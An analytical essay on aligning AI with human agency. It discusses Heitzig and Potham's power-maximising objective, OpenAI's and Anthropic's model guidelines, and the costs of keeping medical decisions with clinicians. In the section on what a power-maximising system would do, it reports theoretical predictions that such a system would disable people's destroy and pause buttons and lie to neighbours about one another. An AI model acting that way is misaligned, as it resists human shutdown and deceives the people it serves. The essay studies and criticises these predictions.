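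The formula doesn't quite do what it is meant to do. Suppose a woman has two goals worth 10 each, practising medicine and sailing, and an action would raise sailing to 25 but lower medicine to 4. The plain sum rises from 20 to 29. With ζ at −2, the new total is 25 + (−2 × 4) = 17, so the action counts as a loss. But if the action ended her medical career, the penalty would be −2 × 0 and the total would be 25. The system would therefore reject an action that damaged her career but accept one that ended it. A ζ between 0 and 1 avoids this reversal, but a large enough gain in sailing then always makes up for the loss of her career. Subtracting a penalty for the size of the fall would work better. With a penalty of 2 points per point lost, the total would be 17 if her career were damaged and 5 if it ended.

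Mitelut and colleagues also ran simulations in which a person chooses 10,000 times among four actions that pay equally well in the long run. For example, one action pays 1 every time, and another pays 100 but only 1% of the time. In one version, outside events randomly raised or lowered the value of each action, and the person kept choosing all four. The researchers then added an AI adviser that recommended whichever action seemed most valuable to her and, in doing so, made it slightly more valuable. Each increase was 1/200 the size of the random changes, yet she ended up choosing the same action almost every time.

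Such small nudges can have a large effect because they all push in the same direction. Over 10,000 steps, random pushes of size 1 mostly cancel out and typically leave a total of about 100, while nudges of 1/200 in a constant direction add up to 50. Giving the adviser only her starting values, so that it couldn't follow her changing tastes, slowed the narrowing but didn't stop it. As one would expect, a hard limit on how far the adviser could lower the value of an option preserved her choices much better.

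The simulation is meant to warn that recommendations can change what a person values, but the researchers built that effect into it. Real people get bored and talk to others, and some do the opposite of what they are told. The simulation therefore shows how little steady influence would be enough to change a person's values, but it doesn't measure how much influence AI systems have. There is some evidence for the worry, though, because users in the study by Sharma and colleagues gave above-average approval to conversations that risked disempowering them.

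Mitelut and his co-authors think people are bad at judging what will affect their agency in the long run, so they would have AI systems make more of these judgments, perhaps starting with checks against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But a system that judges which of a person's goals are good for them, and counts only those, takes over some of their decisions.

### Serving welfare, or stopping at a floor

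A designer who distrusts intentions could tell the system to maximise welfare directly, but even someone who values agency only for its results has good reason not to. A system that follows instructions will stop when people tell it to, whereas a welfare maximiser would stop only if it calculated that stopping raised welfare. If it measured welfare wrongly, for example by counting cheerful survey answers, it would also misjudge the residents' attempts to correct it.

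A floor under agency limits the damage, but it works differently for a powerful optimiser than for a human government. A council with a floor of 50 would probably leave residents at 60 under the shared plan, because it has no particular reason to look for cuts. A system that maximises welfare subject to the same floor would look for cuts constantly, and would lower agency from 60 to 50 if that raised welfare by a tenth of a point. It would also find any flaw in its designers' measure of agency, so both a floor and a target of maximum power need a measure that is hard to cheat.

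### Counting options

The simplest measure of freedom is the number of options a person has. The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990) that three modest conditions lead to it:

- Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

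They proved that the only consistent ranking that meets all three conditions orders sets by their number of options. For example, if the options are ways of getting to work, the first condition makes having only a bus as good as having only a train. Adding a bicycle to both makes bus-and-bicycle as good as train-and-bicycle. Likewise, having only a bicycle is as good as having only a car, and adding a train to both makes train-and-bicycle as good as train-and-car. So bus-and-bicycle is as good as train-and-car, and the same reasoning applies to any two pairs. Repeating these steps shows that all sets of the same size are equally good, and the second and third conditions together make any larger set better.

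Few people believe the theorem's conclusion, so it is mainly useful for testing the conditions. The third condition is the least plausible. It implies that if having only a train is as good as having only a blue car, then having a train and a red car is as good as having a blue car and a red car, even though the two cars differ only in colour. Sen objected that counting options also ignores how good they are, so three terrible options offer as much freedom as three excellent ones. An AI system that maximised the number of options could succeed by offering the same car in many colours.

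### From options to power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a more careful measure and a system that would pursue it. The system has a model of how the world works, a list of goals that people might have, and a model of how each person would behave given each goal. It never tries to learn what anyone actually wants. This partly answers the worry about intentions, because narrowing a resident's wants would not by itself raise the system's score. Five equations lead from a single goal to the system's choice of action.

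The first gives C, a person's capability to reach one goal. If the world already meets the goal, C is 1. Otherwise, C = γ × (the average C at the next step), where γ is slightly below 1. C is therefore the chance that she would reach the goal if she pursued it, reduced a little for delay. With γ at 0.99, a goal she is certain to reach in three steps has a C of 0.97.

The second adds up her goals to give her individual power, I:

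I = log₂(ΣC^ζ)

Heitzig and Potham's ζ, which is unrelated to the penalty above, must exceed 1. They suggest 2, which means the formula squares each C before adding. If she can reach any of four goals for certain, the sum is 4 and her power is 2 bits, where one bit is a reliable choice between two things. If she has only a 50% chance of reaching each, the sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1 and her power is 0 bits. Without the squaring, four goals with a 50% chance each would count as much as two certain ones.

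The third equation combines everyone's power at one moment:

P = −log₂(Σ2^(−ξI))

The number ξ can be anything above 0, and higher values give more protection to the least powerful. With ξ at 1 and two people who have 4 bits between them, the results are:

| Power of each person | Σ2^(−I) | P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits and 2 bits | 1/4 + 1/4 | 1.00 |
| 3 bits and 1 bit | 1/8 + 1/2 | 0.68 |
| 4 bits and 0 bits | 1/16 + 1 | −0.09 |

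The fourth equation extends this over time and uncertainty:

L = −log₂ E[(Σγᵣᵗ × 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

Here *t* counts steps from now, γᵣ discounts later steps, E averages over possible futures, and η and ρ set how strongly the system avoids uneven and risky paths. With η and ρ at 1 and almost no discounting, two periods at 1 bit each give an L of 0, while 2 bits followed by none gives −0.32. For a single period, a coin toss between 2 bits and 0 gives 0.68, while a certain 1 bit gives 1.00. A system with this target would therefore prefer a certain amount of power for people to a gamble with the same average.

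In the last equation, the system picks each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power expected to follow from the action. With β at 1, an action whose Q is one bit higher is twice as likely to be picked, and with β at 5 it is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham don't want the system to always take the top-scoring action, because their measure will almost certainly miss some subtle parts of power, and a system that maximized the score might sacrifice them.

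### Losses that nobody else's gain can make up

Most of the form of the third equation follows from conditions that Heitzig and Potham set in advance. One of them, the *limited trade-off* axiom, requires that some losses of power by one person be too large for any gain by an equally powerful person to offset. With ξ at 1, this happens if two people have 1 bit each and one of them falls to 0. Before the loss, each person's term in the sum is 1/2, for a total of 1. Afterwards, the loser's term alone is 1, and the other person's stays above zero however powerful she becomes, so the sum exceeds 1 and P is lower than before.

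They also prove that no gain to *k* other people who each have 1 bit can make up for one person's fall from 1 bit to 0 if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1.

| ξ | Number of people whose gains cannot make up for the loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 |

To protect one resident's last choice against the gains of a million others, designers would need to set ξ to about 20. An earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), recommended a ξ of at least 1 to protect a person's "last" bit of power. The 2026 axioms allow any positive ξ. A ξ of 0.5 still satisfies the relevant axiom, but someone has to lose 2 bits before an equally powerful person's gain can't make up for the loss. The axioms therefore specify the form of the protection, but whoever sets ξ decides its strength,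 which is the main moral question.

The protection also applies only between people. Suppose a resident can vote yes or no and eat one kind of breakfast cereal, which gives her two possible results, or 1 bit. If the system takes away her vote and offers her 16 cereals, she has 4 bits. Because the measure treats all goals alike, this counts as a large increase in her power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that dividing some goals into more variants than others can distort the result, as in the example of the red and blue cars. One suggestion is to treat every possible state of the world as a goal. This avoids the need for a list of goals, but someone still has to decide how finely the model divides the world.

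The third equation also causes problems when the number of people varies. With ξ at 1, it gives a P of 2 for one person with 2 bits, but a P of 1 for two such people. The paper assumes a fixed group, so this comparison doesn't arise there. A real system that could influence how many people are born would need a different formula.

### What a power-maximising system would do

Heitzig and Potham derive several attractive kinds of behaviour from small models. For one, the system wouldn't overwhelm people with choices. If a person picks the option she wants about 53% of the time when she has 19 options, the system would offer her about 19. That gives her 2.4 bits of power, whereas with 100 options she would make so many mistakes that her power would fall to 1.5 bits.

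It would also check instructions before carrying them out. If a person makes a mistake 10% of the time and γ is 0.99, obeying at once gives her a capability of 0.89. Asking her to confirm once raises this to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because she has to wait and may make a mistake when confirming, so the system asks once and then obeys. It would also make binding promises about its own behaviour, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

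A less welcome prediction is that the system would usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because destruction would permanently remove the help that gives them power. In one simulation, a person had 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it. The system disabled the destroy button if there was more than a negligible chance that she would press it. It left the pause button working only while the chance of her pressing it at any step was below about 1 in 11, so someone who often wanted to stop the system would be unable to.

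The system might also deceive people about one another. If neighbours would save water only if they believed the others were doing so, it could falsely tell each of them that the others were. It might also end up with more power than anyone it served, for instance by doing research whose results only it could understand. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such effects are bad, since each occurs only when it raises human power by their measure. That isn't very reassuring, because a person who knew that the system had lied about her neighbours might well say that the measure had left something out.

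These are predictions from theory, some of them informal, and nobody has yet tested them with a large system and real people. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

### Power that nobody uses

The most serious problem for this target is that the measure counts the power people hold, not what they do with it. C depends on what a resident *would* achieve if she had a certain goal, even if she never forms, chooses or acts on that goal.

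Suppose a woman in the self-run region could take up any one of eight projects, with a 50% chance of success at each. The sum is 8 × 1/4 = 2, so she has 1 bit of power. In a version of the AI-run region where the system grants requests, she could ask for any of the eight and be certain to get it, so she has 3 bits. She still has 3 bits if she asks for nothing for forty years and lets the system arrange her days. A system that maximised this measure could therefore choose the AI-run plan and leave her with an agency score near 20.

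Defenders can reply that power is the part of agency worth protecting. A person who is fasting has the power to eat, which a starving person lacks. A target that rewarded deciding would also give the system a reason to bother people with choices that some of them would rather avoid. This is a good reason not to reward activity as such. But the two women's lives still differ in agency, and a target based on power leaves out any value that exercising skill and judgement has in itself.

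A person can even score well on this measure through luck. Suppose a hospital, a school and a bridge will all open next year whatever a resident does. If each opening counts as one of her possible goals, all three have a C close to 1, and she gets about 1.6 bits from events she can't influence. The 2026 axioms allow such overlapping goals. The same problem arises in Keleher's case of the cake that Bailey happens to bake. If designers allow only goals that exclude one another, she has one attainable goal when the future is fixed and gets 0 bits, which is more sensible.

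Unused power also tends to be fragile. The woman with 3 bits has them only while the system works and does as she asks. Heitzig and Potham's basic target gives the system no particular reason to keep her from depending on it. They suggest making the system plan as if, at every step, it had a small chance of breaking down or turning against people. It would then have a reason to teach her to manage without it.

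Heitzig and Potham mention another use of the measure that seems more promising than maximising it. A system could follow its user's instructions but rule out any action expected to leave people with less long-term power than they would have if their present level continued. People could then decide how much of their power to use. The measure would still need fixing, since a wider choice of cereals could make up for losing votes. They also warn that such limits may sometimes be impossible to satisfy.

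### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

No major developer is known to train its leading models to maximise a formula for human power. OpenAI and Anthropic instead describe in prose what they want from their models, and both descriptions explicitly include human agency.

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, facilitating human agency and acting with care. The order may not be a ranking, but OpenAI does single out faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and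 act for themselves". This requires more than obedience, because a model can obey someone without making her better at choosing.

The new Spec also deals with the gap between what people ask for and what they would want on reflection. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she might regret it and help her think it through. But in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment" and risks paternalism. If she still wants to send the email, the model shouldn't treat its forecast of her regret as her decision. The Spec also requires models to support human oversight and human attempts to shut them down, so OpenAI's models should not disable the destroy button, however valuable their help is.

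This is mainly the first target in the table, following instructions, with some protection against its known failures. Its main weakness is that much of this protection depends on the user. Newsroom America describes the new guidance on supporting agency as defaults, and Mowshowitz says users can override many of the Spec's principles, so a resident who wants to hand over everything can probably do so. Mowshowitz also says that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters.

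Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on rules. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's choices, including ones it would not make, and to support their empowerment by default. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. Dependence on Claude is acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve.

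In the terms used for the regional case, this is a limited weight, and a fairly high one for choices that affect only the chooser. It is closer to Mill's position than to Feinberg's, because the chooser's welfare still counts as a reason. The test of reflection, like Bruckner's reliance on a person's own appraisal, is less trustworthy after years of dependence.

Neither document gives a value for *w*, and both are easier to apply to one person's request than to a whole region. The constitution asks Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately and not to weaken people's ability to think for themselves. But an elected council that drifts into the AI-run plan one purchase at a time does nothing illegitimate, and every model involved could respect its users' choices.

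### Keeping the choice reversible

If nobody knows how much agency is worth, developers could aim to keep the alternatives available rather than build in an answer. Anthropic's constitution takes this approach to one part of the problem. It calls for extreme caution about giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could not take back, and for avoiding such decisions for now wherever possible.

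The argument is stronger than a general appeal to caution because it can persuade someone who currently favours the AI-run plan. Suppose a councillor is 90% confident that a point of agency is worth 0.05 points of welfare and sees a 10% chance that it is worth 0.45. She expects the region to find out which figure is right in ten years.

| Plan | Score if *w* is 0.05 | Score if *w* is 0.45 | Average |
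|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 83 | 107 | 85.4 |
| AI-run | 86 | 94 | 86.8 |

On average, the AI-run plan is better by 1.4 points a year. But suppose that residents who adopt it can never leave, while residents under the shared plan can switch at any time. If the region keeps the shared plan until it knows which plan is better and then chooses that one, its average score from then on is 0.9 × 86 + 0.1 × 107 = 88.1, or 1.3 points a year more than under the AI-run plan. Waiting ten years loses 14 points, which the region recovers in a little under 11 more years, and it is ahead from then on.

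The result depends on the AI-run plan being hard to leave. If residents could always return to the shared plan, the region would lose nothing by adopting the AI-run plan now and going back if necessary. If they had an even chance of returning, waiting would gain only 0.65 points a year, and the region would need about 21 years to make up the loss. So the argument supports making the AI-run plan easier to leave at least as much as it supports rejecting the plan.

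It also has limits that its supporters sometimes overlook. Waiting is irreversible for some people, because a patient who dies under the shared plan of something the AI-run plan would have cured can't benefit from a better decision ten years later. It is also unclear what would settle the question. Philosophers have long disagreed about the value of free choice, and if they still disagree in ten years, the same reasoning would justify waiting another ten. The region could set a decision date in advance, with a rule for what to do if the evidence is no clearer by then. It would also have to keep the people who will decide from growing so used to one plan that they can no longer judge the other.

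A system that treated every irreversible act as a threat would serve people badly, because people exercise agency partly by making commitments that are hard to undo, such as having a child, selling a house or publishing a book. Heitzig and Potham's system handles this reasonably well. It may ask again before doing something permanent, since obeying removes the person's chance to change her mind. But it eventually obeys, because otherwise she could never reach a goal that requires a permanent step.

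The case for reversibility is therefore strongest for transfers of control that bind everyone, including people who didn't agree to them and people not yet born. In those cases, a legal right to dismiss the system isn't enough if nobody remembers how to run a ward. The region could test whether it could still use that right by running one hospital without the system for a week every year, and it could treat a failed test as a reason to stop delegating until the staff can pass.

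## Work out what it costs to leave work to people

Running a hospital without its AI system for a week every year keeps the staff in practice, but they will make some mistakes that week that the system would have avoided. Anyone who wants people to keep some of the work, whether by law or through an AI system's alignment target, should work out how much harm those extra mistakes do and who suffers it. A simple formula gives a first estimate:

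cost = decisions × (people's error rate − system's error rate) × harm per error + harm from delay

If people make fewer errors than the system, the first part is negative, and leaving the work to them does good.

### A million decisions a year

Suppose 2,000 clinicians in a network of clinics make a million decisions a year and get 5% of them wrong, while an AI system would get 3% wrong. With an average error, the patient loses 0.02 healthy life-years, or about a week of life in full health. The clinicians make 50,000 errors and the system would make 30,000, so patients lose an extra 20,000 × 0.02 = 400 healthy life-years a year when clinicians make the decisions, or 0.2 per clinician. If the clinicians bore this loss themselves, each would give up 73 days of healthy life every year to keep making the decisions. The practice week alone accounts for a loss of just under 8 healthy life-years.

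If one patient in 200 loses another 0.02 healthy life-years because a clinician takes longer to decide, the total rises from 400 to 500. The figures below exclude losses from delay unless stated otherwise.

Money can matter more than either. Suppose each clinician costs £80,000 a year more than the system would for the same work, or £160 million a year in total, and the region could save a healthy life-year elsewhere for every £40,000 it spent. The £160 million would save 4,000 healthy life-years, ten times as many as are lost through the errors. But if the region would pay the clinicians an income anyway, most of the financial saving would disappear. The calculation should also include some practical benefits of human work, such as the clinicians' enjoyment of their jobs and their usefulness when the system fails.

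### Keeping a tenth of the decisions

If clinicians keep a tenth of the decisions, chosen at random, the loss falls to 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 40 healthy life-years. The clinicians also keep only a tenth of the work, so the trade-off is no better in itself. It improves if agency has diminishing returns, or if the region chooses the tenth carefully.

| Decisions that clinicians keep | Clinicians' error rate | System's error rate | Harm per error | Yearly cost |
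|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 5% | 3% | 0.02 | 40 |
| Minor complaints | 5% | 3% | 0.005 | 10 |
| The gravest cases | 5% | 3% | 0.1 | 200 |
| Cases that defeat the system | 8% | 10% | 0.02 | −40 |

Reserving the gravest cases for people loses more healthy life-years than any other option in the table, though many would instinctively choose it. Reserving the cases the system fails on saves 40 healthy life-years, but only if somebody can identify them in advance.

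Sharing the reserved work equally would leave each clinician with 50 decisions a year, about one a week. That may be too few to keep them competent. If their error rate rose to 7%, leaving the random tenth to them would lose 80 healthy life-years instead of 40. Giving all the reserved work to 200 clinicians would keep them in practice, but the other 1,800 would get no practice. Having clinicians approve everything the system does would not avoid this choice, because human review can itself lower accuracy.

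Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, would divide work between AI and clinicians by type of task. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports their view that AI increasingly matches or beats doctors at diagnosis, but that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. They want a person to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome. Accountability is a weaker reason than it sounds, because a hospital can be accountable for a machine's decision, as it is for its scanners. The need to weigh the patient's circumstances is a better reason, provided that clinicians do it well.

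### How far apart real error rates are

The invented rates are close to some published ones. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) studied 461 visits to an American virtual urgent-care clinic. An AI system interviewed each patient by chat and recommended a diagnosis and treatment. A physician with access to those recommendations then saw the patient by video and decided what to do. Experienced physicians rated both the AI's recommendations and the treating physician's decisions.

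| Rating | AI | Treating physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

If the gap were 1.8 percentage points instead of 2, the invented clinics would lose 360 healthy life-years by leaving decisions to people. But the harmful ratings correspond to only about 13 visits for the AI and 21 for the physicians, so chance could explain the difference. The raters also knew which recommendations came from the AI, and the AI's maker funded the study and employed some of the people who worked on it. A "potentially harmful" rating doesn't mean that anyone was harmed. The visits took place in mid-2024, so the study probably understates what the best current systems can do.

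In 133 of the 639 visits with complete records, the system wasn't confident enough to give a full recommendation, and the comparison leaves those visits out. They are natural candidates for work to reserve for people, though nobody measured whether physicians handled them better than the system would have. Among the visits compared, the raters preferred the AI's recommendation in 20.8% and the physician's in 11.3%. The physicians were better at adjusting to what patients told them during the consultation, which gives Parsons and Rodman some support.

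The gap is larger in fact-checking. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a leading model of mid-2026 would do 3.4 percentage points better than amateurs who had its advice. But a wrong verdict on a Wikipedia sentence usually does much less harm than a wrong prescription.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

A region that doesn't know its system's error rate could let people hand over the work gradually and measure the results. Utah is trying this with acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state has allowed the company Nolla Health to prescribe by AI, for $4.99 a month and with three stages of physician review. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of the stages:

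| Stage | Who prescribes | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients, at least four weeks | AI, with approval | Two physicians approve every prescription beforehand |
| Up to 500 patients, at least eight weeks | AI | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Later patients | AI | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

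ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a slightly different schedule, with one physician approving the first prescriptions, daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027, covers only adults and excludes severe acne. The system can choose only from approved treatments that go on the skin, so most errors should do little harm. The system should also save time, since a patient can get a prescription in 10 to 15 minutes without waiting for an appointment.

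To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state, no serious adverse events, and 95% agreement between the system and physicians. The company says clinicians have already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. Agreement is an awkward test because it treats the physicians' decisions as correct. If clinicians are wrong 5% of the time, even a perfect system would agree with them only 95% of the time. A system that was wrong 3% of the time, in unrelated cases, would agree with them about 92% of the time and fail, despite being more accurate than they are. Physicians who review a proposed treatment may also approve one they wouldn't have chosen, which would inflate the agreement rate.

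The safety test can detect only fairly common problems. If none of 500 patients has a serious event, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%. That uncertainty is reasonable for an acne cream, but a drug that can kill would need far more patients at each stage.

Utah had already tried a similar design for renewing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the state's medical licensing board asked Utah to suspend the pilot in April 2026. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warns that human review in such schemes becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This is a fair worry if errors become more common later, for instance because different patients sign up, but continuous review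 would take up much of the physician time the scheme is meant to free.

Neither the state nor its critics give any weight to physicians' agency. The state reduces physicians' role as evidence of safety accumulates, and the critics want physicians to keep that role because they doubt the evidence. Patients' agency gets more attention, since nobody has to use the acne app and those who do can message a physician at any time.

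### Who decides and who pays

When a clinician keeps making decisions that the system would make better, some of the patients in her 500 decisions lose a total of 0.2 healthy life-years a year, while she loses almost nothing. The woman who manages her own savings earns £1,000 a year less than a fund would pay her, but she bears that loss herself and can stop whenever it seems too high a price for control.

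This makes her claim much stronger. If she enjoys managing the money, or thinks it matters that she does it, she can weigh that against what she loses, and nobody else has to accept her valuation. The clinician's patients would have to accept the clinician's valuation, and most of them have never been asked. The clinician's interest in skilled work still counts for something, but she needs a justification that she could give to the patient she misdiagnosed.

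The line isn't perfectly sharp. Someone who mismanages his diabetes suffers most of the harm himself, but he may need an ambulance that another patient is waiting for, and his children may lose a father. Collective decisions fall in between. If residents vote to keep human clinicians, most of those who fall ill will have had a vote, but some will have voted against it and others will be children too young to vote.

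### Research that delays a cure

Research is a test case for this distinction, because scientists often love their work for its own sake. Suppose a disease takes 100,000 healthy life-years every year, and an AI system would find a cure in eight years, while 5,000 human researchers would take ten. Leaving the work to people would lose 200,000 healthy life-years, all because of the two-year delay. The researchers would put in 50,000 years of work, so the loss is 4 healthy life-years per year of work, or 20 times the figure for the clinicians.

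Leaving medical research to people does that much harm because every patient has to wait, even if the researchers never make a mistake. A mathematician who spends ten years on a theorem with no foreseeable use delays nobody's treatment, so her claim to work without the machine is close to the claim of the woman with the savings. The medical researcher may care just as much about making her discovery herself, but she would be asking sick people to wait for it.

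These figures assume that discovery is what delays the cure. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026), the physician Emilia Javorsky argues that superintelligent AI may be unable to cure cancer in the way companies promise. If clinical trials took up most of the time and AI brought the cure forward by only two months, leaving the research to people would lose about 0.33 healthy life-years per researcher-year, which is still more than in the clinics.

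The same podcast sets out the argument that anyone who slows AI down is in effect letting people die, but this argument treats all reasons for delay alike. Slowing AI to prevent a catastrophe may save more lives than the delay loses, including patients' lives, but slowing it so that scientists can keep the satisfaction of discovery has no such benefit to offset the deaths.

### Teslo and the people who would be cured

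Ruxandra Teslo argues in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (2026) that cures won't address what people fear about AI. She thinks Americans' complaints about data centres' water and electricity use often express a vaguer fear that machines will make people unnecessary. She cites an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, in which 64% worried about losing jobs to AI. In other polling, people strongly preferred good jobs to income support, which suggests to her that they fear losing control and a place in society as well as pay.

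Technology leaders have replied by promising to cure cancer. Teslo, who has a background in biology and considers curing disease a noble aim, thinks this reply treats people as creatures with only material needs. She suggests it appeals because modern societies can talk clearly about health and comfort but have lost much of their language for dignity and purpose. She concludes that a vague promise of cures isn't worth "a form of permanent deprecation of most humans' existence".

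Teslo is both predicting what will calm people and judging what is worth having. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes the prediction. In a post quoted in Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, he accepts that most people find the promise deceptive, but says that what will work is "actually curing cancer". He could be right about trust and Teslo about purpose, since a laid-off teacher may be grateful for her mother's recovery and still feel useless. The polling on jobs is also weaker evidence than Teslo suggests. People may prefer a job to income support because they doubt that a government would keep paying.

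A patient could answer Teslo's judgement by saying that illness is more than a material problem because it takes away work, plans and independence, and death ends all the agency a person has left. She could add that people who fear feeling unnecessary are asking her to die so that they can feel needed.

The strength of this reply depends on how the losses are distributed. Suppose a cancer cure would save a region of a million people 10,000 healthy life-years a year. That averages under four days per person, and many residents might gladly give up four days a year to remain in charge of their society. But the loss might fall on just 500 people, who would each lose 20 years. Before anyone knows who will fall ill, a resident could reasonably accept that risk for the sake of a life in which people are needed, but this choice is much harder to defend to someone who already has cancer.

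Some people at high risk want AI development to slow down. Emma Pierson writes in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* that she learned at 20 that she carried a mutation with a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Her view deserves particular weight because she might die as a result of a slowdown. She can accept that risk for herself, but a general slowdown would impose it on patients who disagree with her.

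Teslo deliberately leaves open whether society has to choose between cures and human purpose. The region in our example might not have to, at least not completely. Residents could let machines search for drugs, where delay kills, and keep much of the teaching and budgeting for themselves, where a somewhat worse decision usually does less harm. This wouldn't satisfy the displaced researchers, but it would preserve far more agency for each life-year lost than a general ban on AI would.

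### Letting each person choose

If the main complaint is that patients lose health for the sake of clinicians' agency without agreeing to it, the clinics could ask them. According to Utah Department of Commerce (2026), patients and pharmacists in Utah's renewal pilot can always request review by a human physician. Suppose that 20% of the invented clinics' patients, accounting for 20% of the decisions, prefer a clinician to the system. Together they would lose 80 healthy life-years a year, but they would have chosen to accept that loss. The average loss per decision is 0.0004 healthy life-years, or about three and a half hours. A well-informed adult could easily think a conversation with a human doctor is worth that much.

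Someone who opts out of using AI needs to know how much worse her results are likely to be, and the average difference may mislead her if her own case is serious. Opting out is harder to justify when the errors hurt other people. A driver who insists on steering herself endangers pedestrians, and a parent who refuses an AI diagnosis is choosing for a child.

Letting patients opt out also doesn't guarantee clinicians their work. If 20% of patients choose human clinicians, the clinics need only about 400 of their 2,000 clinicians. If 1% do, the clinics need 20, and a patient may have to travel for hours to reach one. Each patient who switches to the system makes the human option slightly worse for those who remain. The region could pay to keep enough clinics open, but it would have to justify spending money that could treat other patients.

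Competition is a bigger problem for people who want to do their own work. Suppose an accountant prepares 100 tax returns a month at £30 each and earns £3,000. With AI she could prepare 300. If all her rivals use AI and she doesn't, competition might push the price down to £10. Her rivals would still earn £3,000 by preparing 300 returns, but she would earn only £1,000. She could keep working without AI, but it would cost her two-thirds of her income. If she started using it under that pressure, an observer couldn't infer that she wanted to delegate.

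A rule that kept AI out of accounting would restore her choice, but each of her 100 customers would go back to paying £20 more. They would be worse off for the sake of her agency, as the clinician's patients are, though they would lose money rather than health. Customers might vote to accept this for an occupation they valued, and a direct subsidy would show them how much they were paying.

Some competition is only about rank. If every job applicant uses AI to polish their letter, the same number of people get hired and nobody is better off. Employers could have everyone write by hand at the interview, much as chess organisers ban engines, and almost nothing would be lost. Hospitals would lose more by reserving work for clinicians, because a patient who gets a worse diagnosis is worse off even if every other hospital makes the same mistake.
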